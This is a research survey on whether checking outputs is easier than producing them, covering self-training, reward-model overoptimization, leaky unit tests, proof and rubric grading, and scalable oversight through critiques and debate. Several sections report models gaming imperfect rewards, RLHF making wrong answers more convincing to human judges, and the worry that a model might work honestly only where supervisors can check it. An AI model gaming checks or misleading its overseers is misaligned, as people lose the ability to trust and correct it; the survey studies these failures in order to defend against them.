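Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to check improves solving, but not the other way round. The improvement in solving is the more surprising result, since the copy trained to check never earned a reward for solving anything. It also wrote shorter solutions. At 7 billion parameters, it used about a quarter as many tokens as the copy trained to solve.

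The second half holds only for the two smaller models. At 7 billion parameters, training to solve raised checking accuracy by 4.4 points, almost as much as the 5.0 points from training to check. Three models are too few to establish whether this depends on model size.

Zhou and colleagues observed that a model often checks a solution by solving the problem again. This probably explains the transfer, because rewarding correct verdicts would then also reward correct solving. If so, the result shows how closely solving and checking overlap in mathematics, not that checking is easier to learn.

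In some cases, ordinary training also raised scores only slightly, so it was easy to match. With the smallest model, a majority vote over many answers scored 52.2% on MATH-500 before training, 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to check. On the harder AIME 2025 problems, the 7-billion-parameter model did clearly worse after training to check, at 11.7% compared with 18.1%. Related Qwen models have improved on mathematics even with random rewards, so a control run with random verdict labels would be useful.

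Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models their best average results, 22.7% and 40.3%. Alternating takes extra computation, but the results suggest that practice at checking adds something that practice at solving does not.

### Training on a model's own verdicts

Chen and colleagues relied on an answer key, but a model that can partly check its own answers could instead train on the ones it accepts, with no outside information. Song and colleagues tried this on GSM8K with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, repeating the process with each new version of the model. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed for every model size. Some of the first round's improvement came only from learning the required answer format.

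The gap closes because the wrong answers that survive a round are the ones the verifier accepted. If the verifier repeated its verdicts exactly, a second round would change nothing. Written verdicts vary from one attempt to the next, so a second round can reject some of the remaining wrong answers. The probability of "Correct" doesn't vary in this way, which may be why the gap vanished after a single round when Song and colleagues used it.

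Repeated rounds also reduced the variety of the answers. Pass@k rose for small k but fell for large k, because on some questions the model settled on a wrong answer that it judged correct. The same happened when a 72-billion-parameter model judged the answers of a 7-billion-parameter one, but not when Song and colleagues used an answer key. Yue and colleagues did find a drop at large k when they trained with GRPO and an answer key, so perfect labels don't prevent it under every training method.

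A majority vote is another way for a model to supply its own labels. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 answers to each problem, treated the most common answer as correct, and rewarded every answer that agreed with it. On three sets of competition problems that were not in the training data, accuracy peaked at roughly double its starting level. When the training problems came from MATH or past AIME competitions, this peak matched the result of training on the true answers.

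On a harder training set called DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about three quarters of the level reached by training on the true answers, then collapsed because the model overoptimized the reward. It had learned to end almost every response with the same final answer, whatever the problem, which earned the highest possible reward since all 32 answers agreed.

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to prevent or delay the collapse:

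- Stopping at the peak, which they could identify by holding out 1% of the training problems with their true answers.
- Taking the majority answers from the original model once, before training, so that the model cannot change its own labels.
- Training only on the third of the problems where the original model's answers agreed most.

The second remedy worked about as well as labels that changed during training, so most of the benefit was already present in the original model's votes. These gains are weak evidence of a gap, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved with random rewards, and majority voting involves no check of whether an individual solution is sound. Voting may mostly reinforce the answers the model already tends to give.

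Several different models could supply information that one model lacks. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, had three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters answer each problem in turn. Each model saw the earlier answers, and the last answer served as the reference. Without an answer key, the models improved by an average of 2.2 to 4.3 points on three sets of mathematics problems, and their average gap shrank by 26% to 40%.

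The reason the method works is less clear. It trains each model on its own response and makes the update larger when that response does little to predict the final answer. Feng and colleagues describe this as correcting models that disagree with the group, but the update makes the model's own response more likely, even if it was wrong. Any successful training of this kind should shrink the gap, as it did here, because a model that has learned from its verdicts has less left to gain from them.

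### Where the gap is missing

Factual recall comes closest to having no gap at any model size, at least when a model judges its own answers. A model cannot recall a fact it never learned by thinking for longer, and a false memory that produces a wrong answer also makes that answer look right. Another model or a search engine can still verify the answer if it has the missing fact. Summaries scored by ROUGE-L against a hidden reference are a similar case, and the two-word summaries were also designed to lack a gap.

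Song and colleagues found no gap on small sudoku puzzles for nearly all the models they tested. The puzzle and the proposed solution contain everything needed for the check, but the models could not carry it out. Better models or a short program can do the check.

In mathematics, neither the weakest nor the strongest models have a useful gap between checking answers and producing them. The smallest models cannot judge their own work. Strong models have little room to improve on problems they nearly always solve, and their remaining mistakes are hard to spot. The gap is largest for models in between, which solve a problem on some attempts and make visible errors on the others. Nearly all of these measurements use problems with a short final answer, so they don't show how well models grade long proofs, where every step has to be right.

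## Training against imperfect checkers: tests, proof graders, rubrics and reward models

Most of what people ask language models to write has no answer key, so developers score it with checkers that are sometimes wrong, such as test suites, models that grade proofs, lists of criteria and reward models. How much a generator can gain from such a checker depends on how often the checker is wrong, and on whether selection or training favors the outputs it misjudges.

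### What a noisy score is worth

Suppose the true quality of an answer and the verifier's score for it are both normally distributed, with a correlation of ρ. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove that best-of-N sampling then gains ρ times as much quality as it would with a perfect verifier. If quality and score both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then

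quality = ρ · score + √(1 − ρ²) · error,

where the error is independent of the score and averages 0. Picking the answer with the highest score leaves the average error at 0, so the expected quality of that answer is ρ times its expected score.

The highest of 100 such scores is about 2.51 on average, so with 100 answers a perfect verifier improves quality by 2.51 standard deviations, and a verifier with ρ = 0.5 improves it by 1.25. A perfect verifier would gain about 1.25 from six answers. To gain 2.51, the noisy verifier would have to choose among roughly two million. A simpler formula, N^(1/ρ²), gives 100 million, but Reddy M and Karmakar warn that it greatly overstates how many answers are needed at practical values of N.

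A correlation measured over ordinary answers also overstates how well the verifier can compare the highest-scoring ones. If the correlation between score and quality is ρ = 0.5 overall, it is only about 0.18 among the top 1% of answers by score, because their scores are similar but their quality still varies a lot. The calculation above already accounts for this. Under its assumptions, more samples always help, but each additional one helps less.

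Real verifiers can do worse than that, because some answers exploit them. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that earns a higher score than any ordinary answer, although the answer is only of average quality. Such rare answers barely change the overall correlation, but a large sample will probably contain one, and best-of-N will then pick it. These are the expected gains in standard deviations:

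| N | Perfect verifier | Noisy verifier, ρ = 0.5 | Noisy verifier, with the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 0.00 |

Training can do more damage than selection, because it changes what the model writes. A trick that starts out in one answer in 1,000 can become common, and the model may start writing answers unlike any used to measure the correlation.

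Reddy M and Karmakar observed a similar rise and fall in a small search for four-step programs that turn given inputs into given outputs. When they selected programs by running them, the best of 2,048 candidates matched 83% of the examples. When they instead used a crude trained verifier based only on a program's length and operations, the match rate rose until there were about 512 candidates, then fell to 10% at 2,048, barely above the 8% from choosing at random. In a larger set of programs, the match rate with a learned verifier leveled off instead of falling.

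The correlation predicted performance poorly outside the idealized case. One verifier with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved only 32% of what a perfect verifier did at N = 4,096. But some language-model judges with a correlation of only about 0.12 still achieved 74% at N = 32, because they were good at picking out the top answers. Developers therefore have to test a verifier on selected answers to know how it will behave under selection.

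### Overoptimization

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how true quality changes as a generator is optimized against a reward model. Human labels would have cost too much, so the paper used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and trained smaller reward models on its comparison labels. As a generator was optimized against a smaller model, that model's score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell.

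They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, which is zero when the generator gives answers the same probabilities as the starting model and grows as the two move apart. For best-of-N it is ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 3.6 for N = 100. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

- Best-of-N: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

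The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the starting score at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the curve's form using values of N up to 1,000, then confirmed it with values up to 60,000.

Normally distributed noise cannot explain the fall, because with such noise the gold score would keep rising along with the small model's score. Larger reward models and more comparisons improved gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger generator gained less from optimization, though its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Penalizing drift from the starting model had about the same effect as stopping early.

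Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the results depend on the number of comparisons, M. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the best achievable gain grows as √(log M). In its idealized model, M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about any others. A verifier can therefore do no better than pick the best of those answers, and the highest of many normally distributed values grows very slowly with their number. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by only about 40%.

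Aouad and colleagues tested the rule over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller reward models. With the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain and log M explained 99.0%, so the exact form remains uncertain. Growth proportional to M or √M fitted far worse. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, so the rule may not hold for a generator that changes during training.

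*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that direct methods such as DPO, which train without a separate reward model, also overoptimize. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods well when GPT-4's preferences are used as the measure of true quality. Avoiding overoptimization is therefore not a reason to choose DPO over RLHF.

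Retraining the reward model on fresh labels helps. When Reddy M and Karmakar trained a generator with GRPO against a fixed reward model, the reward model's scores rose while the true reward, measured by running the programs, fell by 90%. In another run, they kept retraining the reward model on true results for a tenth of the data, and the true reward ended up six times as high as in the first run. The same effect may explain part of the advantage of online RLHF, which updates the reward model on the generator's latest answers.

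### Unit tests

A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A wrong program passes if no test covers its mistake. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) gives an example from training on software repairs. A fix to Django, a web framework, needed tests in two places, but a model wrote tests for only one, so a wrong fix earned the reward.

Estimates of how often tests accept wrong programs depend on what is counted. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) cites a false-positive rate of 6.5% in a sample of 101 examples from LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. It also checked 216 repaired programs that passed their tests but differed from the reference solution, and found that 4 (1.85%) were wrong. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, cites an audit of two software-repair benchmarks in which 25% to 28.5% of the tasks accepted at least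 one wrong solution. That figure counts tasks instead of programs, so it can be high even if most programs that pass are right.

Repeated sampling can't make up for tests that accept wrong programs. If a model keeps writing programs until one passes, the chance that the result is right equals the share of right programs among those that pass. Suppose the tests for a problem accept every right program and 10% of wrong ones. If 30% of the programs a model writes are right, the one that passes has an 81% chance of being right, no matter how many attempts the model makes. If only 5% are right, the chance is 34%.

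Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found such a limit on two sets of simple Python problems. They selected programs with the original tests and judged them with much larger test suites. Among programs that passed the original tests, weaker models had a larger share of wrong ones. In many cases, a weaker model with unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

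They also calculated how many attempts to allow if a right program earns 1 point and a wrong one that passes loses up to 8. The best number was often below ten, even when the attempts themselves lost no points. Problems that take many attempts tend to be hard, so a program that finally passes is more likely to be wrong. For weak models and large penalties, the best number was zero.

Training on weak tests could be worse, because the same wrong program earns the reward every time, so the errors don't average out as random ones tend to. Zhang compared two sets of GRPO runs that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 Python problems. One set used the original tests, about three per problem, and the other used about 105 automatically generated tests per problem.

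The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.4 percentage points but had little effect on what the model learned. On new problems, the model trained with more tests did only 0.2 points better, and the difference was probably no more than 0.75. Of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger test suite, an audit confirmed 48% as wrong. The share of such programs was at its long-run level from the first steps of training. The untrained model made the same mistakes, so training seems to have rewarded existing errors without teaching the model to look for gaps in the tests.

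This result is reassuring only for short problems, small models and runs of 400 training steps. A more capable model trained for longer might learn to exploit gaps in the checker that this one did not. Zhang also cites experiments in which deliberately adding systematic false positives sometimes made training collapse.

Adding tests can introduce new grading errors. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes generated tests that caught incorrect programs but also failed correct ones, because the inputs took too long to process or broke the rules of the problem. Generated tests were therefore kept only if enough programs known to be correct still passed.

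Finding a mistake in code is often easier than writing a correct program, and running tests nearly always takes less effort. But a program can pass an ordinary test suite and still be wrong.

### Long proofs

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines proofs written in ordinary mathematical language, which neither tests nor an answer key can check. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solved problems from recent mathematics olympiads and similar competitions. Experts spent more than 500 hours grading 1,860 steps in 200 of the solutions. They marked a step wrong if it lacked justification or relied on an earlier mistake, and judged 58% of the steps right.

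The three models also graded their own solutions. For each problem, Pandit and colleagues compared the share of steps the model got right with the share of steps on which its verdict matched the experts'. The second share was higher on all but a few problems, which they interpret as a sign that checking a solution tends to be easier than producing one.

This comparison sets a very low bar. A grader that accepts every step without checking agrees with the experts on exactly the steps that are right, so its two numbers are equal. To do better, a grader only has to reject more wrong steps than right ones.

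By this standard, checking would count as easier than solving for Llama-3.3-70B, one of the 29 graders in the benchmark, even though it misses most mistakes. Its scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the right steps and rejected only about 10% of the wrong ones. It would therefore agree with the experts on about 61% of all steps, slightly more than the 58% it would get by accepting every step.

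A more useful measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the acceptance and rejection rates, as in Davidson and colleagues' tests of factual checking. Accepting everything scores only 50%:

| Grader | Balanced accuracy, single steps | Balanced accuracy, whole solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5% | 89.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4% | 85.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.1% | 83.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 78.2% |
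| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.3% | 57.0% |

The results for whole solutions give better support for a gap between grading and solving. A solution counts as right only if every step is right, so a solver has to avoid every mistake, while a grader can reject a solution after finding one. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were entirely right. If it could judge solutions only to problems it could solve, and guessed on the rest, its balanced accuracy would be about 53%. It scored 78.2%. The two figures don't cover the same solutions, since Claude also graded the other models' solutions, but the difference is large.

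Good checking took a lot of computation, though. When gpt-oss-120B reasoned for longer, its score for judging single steps rose from 61 to 75 on a measure that penalizes accepting everything. With the smaller gpt-oss-20B, a majority vote over many quick judgments was no better than a single one. Stronger generators' mistakes were harder to find, as on problems with short answers. All three models caught Claude's mistakes most easily, and Gemini was worst at catching its own.

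The strongest models in this test could probably check proofs more easily than write them, but their checking was not especially cheap. Weak graders were cheap but accepted almost everything, so training against them would reward wrong proofs nearly as often as right ones.

### Rubrics for health advice and fiction

Developers often score advice and stories with a rubric, a list of explicit criteria. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that an overall score doesn't show why one answer is better than another, and that separate criteria can each be checked. For example, "does the answer list the side effects?" leaves less room for error than "is this good advice?"

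In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model writes a rubric for each question using a reference answer, which supplies outside information much as an answer key does in mathematics. Each criterion has a weight and belongs to one of four groups. "Essential" covers facts or safety checks without which an answer fails, "Important" covers reasoning and completeness, "Optional" covers style and extra depth, and "Pitfall" covers common mistakes. A judge model then scores answers against the rubric, and the score is the reward for reinforcement learning.

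*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's own judgment instead of a reference answer or a stronger judge. The paper first tests whether Qwen3 models have a generation-verification gap in short fiction. A model wrote N stories for a prompt, compared every pair and chose the story that won most often. GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen story to a single attempt more than half the time, even with N = 2. The advantage grew with N and was larger for the 8B model than for the 4B model.

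Their training method, RcRL, works as follows:

1. The generator writes eight answers to a prompt.
2. A frozen copy of the starting model compares every pair of answers on one criterion at a time.
3. An answer's reward for a criterion is the share of the other answers it beats.
4. After 100 training steps, a new criterion joins the rubric. It gets half the total weight, and the earlier criteria share the other half.

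The new criteria are meant to prevent overoptimization. When Motwani and colleagues trained models on a single criterion, such as plot coherence, scores on it kept improving, but overall story quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined. With a full but fixed rubric, the reward rose almost to its maximum, but win rates against the starting model did not consistently improve.

The experiments compared RcRL with a version of Rubrics as Rewards and with partial versions of RcRL. All runs trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. For fiction, the table gives the win rate against the starting model, as judged by GPT-5.2. HealthBench tests answers to health questions, and its "consensus" part uses criteria that several medical professionals approved.

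| Training | Fiction | HealthBench | HealthBench consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, absolute scores | 57.5% | +8.3% | +7.5% |
| Separate rubric for each question | – | +13.5% | +10.5% |
| Fixed rubric, pairwise comparisons | 69.6% | – | – |
| Growing rubric, absolute scores | 55.7% | +13.4% | +23.9% |
| Growing rubric, pairwise comparisons (RcRL) | 73.9% | +14.6% | +25.4% |

Motwani and colleagues label the first row Rubrics as Rewards, but the original Rubrics as Rewards method writes a rubric for each question, so the second row is the closer comparison for health advice. RcRL scores only about one point higher than the second row on the full test, but about 15 points higher on the consensus part.

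Comparing answers instead of scoring them produced most of the improvement in fiction, while the growing rubric mattered more in health advice. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a judge can give reliable absolute scores when the criteria are concrete, as in health advice, but has more trouble scoring a story's plot without another story to compare it with.

Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred RcRL's to the starting model's 70.5% of the time. This is some of the stronger evidence for a usable gap between checking and producing writing, because the judge was no stronger than the generator and people confirmed the result. But people supplied the criteria, so some of the improvement may come from their knowledge of what makes a good story.

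### Learning a reward from expert writing

A model that can choose the best of its own stories can't necessarily recognize expert writing. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed a section from well-written research papers, had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 write replacements, and asked the same two models which version was better. The judges preferred the model-written version to the expert's in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the writer and the judge. When they used rubrics written by a model, the model-written version scored higher every time. Training against these judges would move a generator away from expert writing.

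Li and colleagues learn the rubrics from expert texts. Their method, RL-XAR, starts with a prompt that tells a language model how to write rubrics. Another model repeatedly revises this prompt so that expert texts score higher than the generator's under the resulting rubrics. Reinforcement learning then trains the generator on these rubrics, and the process can repeat with new rubrics that target the remaining differences.

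The early rubrics rewarded coverage, so a section that summarized the whole paper did well. Later versions rewarded leaving out what didn't belong in the section. Li and colleagues used the method to train Qwen3.5-27B, with a much larger model as the judge. On a scale where the expert text scores 10, the results were:

| Task | Before training | After training | Blind comparison with the starting model |
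|---|---|---|---|
| Sections of research papers | 8.1 | 9.6 | Preferred 16 to 2 |
| Continuations of stories | 2.8 | 8.2 | Preferred 19 to 1 |
| Sections of Wikipedia articles | 2.7 | 4.0 | – |

The blind comparisons were small, and Li and colleagues did the judging themselves, though the research papers they used were their own, so they knew the subjects well. The scores in the table are less convincing because the rubrics were built to favor expert texts over a model's. They could reward any feature that identifies a human writer, whether or not it improves the text. As a check, Li and colleagues compared weaker human papers with text by GPT-5.6. The human lead shrank from 1.39 points for the best papers to 0.37 for the worst, so the rubrics seem to measure quality to some extent.

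Overoptimization also appeared here. After the first round of training on research papers, the generator scored 11.0 on the rubrics it had trained on, but its score on the next set of rubrics had fallen from 10.4 to 7.0. Training on both sets brought the second score back up. In stories, the average sentence grew to 27 words, compared with 17 in the human originals. A reward computed by a program from features such as sentence length brought the average down to 20 words without lowering the rubric score.

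The judge also had to be capable. When Qwen3.5-27B applied the learned rubrics itself, it ranked a model's stories and Wikipedia sections above those written by people. Li and colleagues think a weak judge may also explain the small improvement on Wikipedia. Because the training judge was much larger than the generator, some of the gains may come from distillation.

In writing, checking thus seems easier than producing when a model compares its own attempts on a specific criterion. But the standard judges failed to recognize expert quality, and RL-XAR needed expert examples and a strong judge to do better. Without them, the main advantage of using a language model to judge writing is its low cost.

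### What human preferences reward besides quality

A reward model fitted to people's choices learns whatever influenced those choices. Length is a standard example, and Lanchantin and colleagues attributed the increasing length of answers in their chat training to this bias. Judges built from language models can have the same bias. When Li and colleagues set no length limit, models wrote sections up to two or three times as long as the originals, and these tended to score higher. The researchers therefore fixed the length in all their main experiments.

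*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that correcting for length in DPO-style training changed the balance between drift and win rate but did not reduce overoptimization, and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on length than larger ones.

This exposes a weakness in Swamy and colleagues' proper-learning hypothesis, which relies on reward models favoring simple functions. "Longer is better" is simpler than almost any description of a good answer. If length and quality are correlated in the comparisons, the reward model may learn to reward length instead of quality, and the generator will then produce long answers that aren't good.

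A reward model is also limited by what its raters know. Li and colleagues argue that people who aren't expert writers cannot reliably identify expert writing, so a reward model trained on their choices cannot either. Motwani and colleagues cite a study of creative writing in which even expert judges agreed only moderately. Raters who cannot verify an answer may also reward one that merely sounds right.

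Comparing two short summaries is probably easier than writing a better one, and a trained reward model can make the comparison with very little compute. But a rater may have to redo much of the work to find a mistake in a long technical answer. The rater can still give a quick preference, but it mostly reflects how good the answer looks.

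## Experiments with judges weaker than the system they judge

Most measurements of the generation-verification gap pair a generator with a verifier of similar or greater ability, so they don't show that a judge can check work far beyond what it could produce. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers miss more of a stronger generator's mistakes, which is a reason to doubt that it can. Scalable oversight is the general problem of supervising a system on tasks where the supervisor cannot reliably judge the results alone.

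### Leike's argument

The best-known case for optimism is Jan Leike's (2022) essay about OpenAI's plans for supervising advanced AI, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. Leike argues that evaluation is easier than generation in most domains. Spectators who could never play professional football can tell who is winning, and shoppers can compare phones they could not build. There are exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether one is genuine, and shoppers are bad at judging nutritional supplements because finding out what a pill contains takes a laboratory.

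In many of these examples the judge gets outside feedback, such as a scoreboard that shows who is winning or a phone battery that does or doesn't last all day. Leike considers it an open question how much easier evaluation is without such feedback. For example, a reviewer may not dare to run a program that could contain malicious code, and rewriting the program from scratch might be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it.

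Leike's talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023) describes how a second model can help the judge. Finding a bug in a large codebase is difficult, but if the second model names the faulty line and an input that makes it fail, a programmer can confirm the bug fairly quickly. But confirming the reported flaws doesn't show that there are no others, as in the earlier exchange about software security.

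Leike proposes extending the idea in levels. People judge level-one tasks alone, and judge level-two tasks with help from an assistant trained only on level-one tasks. Its successor then helps them judge level-three tasks, and so on. The main difficulty is knowing which level a task belongs to. A model may be better than its supervisors at recognizing which tasks they can check, and it could learn to do honest work only on those.

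Leike wants AI systems to do alignment research, meaning research on making AI do what people intend. Leike argues that if such research were as hard to judge as to produce, a person who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else. That explains why the assumption that judging is easier matters, but it is weak evidence about research written to mislead. As an example of the danger, Leike notes that someone who controls only the random numbers in a model's training can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behavior. A reviewer who doesn't know this is possible will approve the training code.

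### Critiques that help people find flaws

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested whether model-written critiques help people judge summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Some people looked for flaws unaided, while others also saw eight critiques from a model. Neither group had a time limit.

People who saw the critiques reported about 50% more flaws. To check that the extra flaws weren't just nitpicks, Saunders and colleagues had writers hide a flaw in some summaries. Readers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with critiques, with a standard error of about 5 points on each figure. The writers judged 73% of the flaws reported without critiques to be valid, and 71% of those reported with critiques.

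The critiques helped, but readers still missed more than half of the hidden flaws. The readers also weren't weaker than the model, since they could do the task themselves, usually within ten minutes, and they rated critiques written by people as more helpful than the model's. The experiment therefore shows that critiques help a competent judge who overlooks things. Helping a judge who doesn't understand the work could be much harder.

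Saunders and colleagues also measured whether models can explain the flaws they detect. They compared three numbers:

- **Generation:** the average quality of a single answer.
- **Discrimination:** the quality of the better of two answers, as picked by the model's own estimate of whether each has a flaw.
- **Critique:** the quality of the better of two answers, as picked by how serious a person finds the model's critique of each.

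Discrimination and critique both beat generation, except on tasks the models couldn't do at all. For summaries, discrimination also beat critique, and the difference stayed about the same as models improved. The models could apparently detect some flaws they didn't put into words. For simple addition and reading comprehension, critique beat discrimination.

The difference between discrimination and critique matters especially for a weak judge. A model's bare verdict that an answer is wrong is useful only to someone who already trusts the model, while an explanation gives the judge something to check. However, Saunders and colleagues suggest that some of the difference in summaries may arise because a model could recognize a particular writer's style and guess that the summary has flaws without knowing what they are. Leike later described the difference as surprisingly small and hard to reproduce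 on other tasks, but worried that it didn't shrink as models got larger.

### When approval rises without accuracy

Training adds a further problem, because a generator rewarded for people's approval may learn to look right instead of being right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about long stories and with programming problems. For the story questions, 35 experienced readers saw which of two answers the model chose and its argument, then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. For the programming problems, 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on tests they wrote themselves.

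RLHF hardly changed how often the models were right, but it changed people's judgments:

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Judgments that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Stories, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
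| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

In the second row, people did worse than a coin toss. The time limit probably contributed. The stories average about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read, so the readers had to rely heavily on the model's argument.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) casts serious doubt on the results for stories. It found that the training code had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. Under these conditions, the generator can learn to sound convincing but can hardly learn to answer correctly.

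Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full stories, used a newer generator, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward also rose. When they kept the other changes but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance. Wen and colleagues told them that the missing information was part of the design, since human judges often have limited information too, but the original paper doesn't mention it.

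Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study or the training on programs, so they haven't refuted the programming result. In the programming experiment, the reward came from the two easiest tests for each problem. After training, wrong programs could pass all the tests the students wrote, and they were harder to read. But the training code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

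Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, and wrong outputs from those models misled people far less often. This suggests that the faulty reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made wrong outputs more convincing. The experiments therefore apply to judges who can see only how an answer looks, and they don't measure how often ordinary RLHF puts people in that position.

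### How a dispute can shorten a check

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a less capable judge. This could make checking easier because the judge only has to settle the point on which the two sides disagree.

For example, suppose two models report different final results for a calculation with 1,024 steps. The judge asks both for the result after step 512. If they agree on it, the disagreement arises in the second half; otherwise, it arises in the first. After ten such halvings, a single step remains where the models agree on the input and disagree on the output. The judge does only that step, instead of all 1,024, and learns which model is wrong there. If one of the models has been honest throughout, its final answer is the right one.

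This procedure depends on the calculation having intermediate results that both sides can state. Many questions don't divide this way. Saunders and colleagues give the example of how to solve climate change. That question leads to complex economic questions, which may require predictions about the effects of climate change, so splitting it can lead back to where it began.

The honest side may also lose if it can't find the mistake in its opponent's argument. A dishonest model could hide one false step in a long argument. Its opponent may know the conclusion is wrong without knowing which step to attack, and the judge then sees a detailed argument on one side and only a denial on the other. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a modified form of debate in 2025 to reduce it.

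Finally, the judge has to be able to do the last step. This is easy in arithmetic, but in law or medicine, assessing the deciding point may require an expert.

### Debate with weaker models as judges

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine question-answering tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for the answers, and the judges included several weaker models. The comparisons were consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it, and the judge answering without help.

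Debate beat consultancy on every task, but Kenton and colleagues note that consultancy was a weak baseline because they assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Judges did clearly better with debate than alone only when the debaters could read an article that was hidden from the judge. Even then, they did no better than judges who read the article themselves. On tasks where the judge saw everything, such as mathematics and logic, debate gave a small advantage or none. Much of its benefit therefore seems to have come from giving judges evidence they couldn't otherwise see.

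The results were more favorable when the models chose which answer to defend. Under consultancy, judges were equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right or wrong answer, so training on their verdicts would have reinforced the consultant's mistakes. When the model had an opponent, judges were much better at noticing a wrong choice and only a little worse at accepting a right one.

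Experiments with more recent models show more clearly when criticism helps. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve a problem and defend its answer. A copy of that model then acted as critic and could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The problems came from competitive programming and from ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer.

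The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score compared with consultancy. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right and wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem instead of just summarizing the models' arguments.

| Task | Strong model (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Gain from critic | Judge checked, without and with critic |
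|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |

With a simpler prompt, the first gain fell to 7.3 points, and the gpt-oss pairing again showed no significant change (−1.6 points). Elasky and colleagues didn't retest the other three pairings. In the three successful pairings, the critic mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers. It gave them something specific to check, such as an input on which a program fails. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

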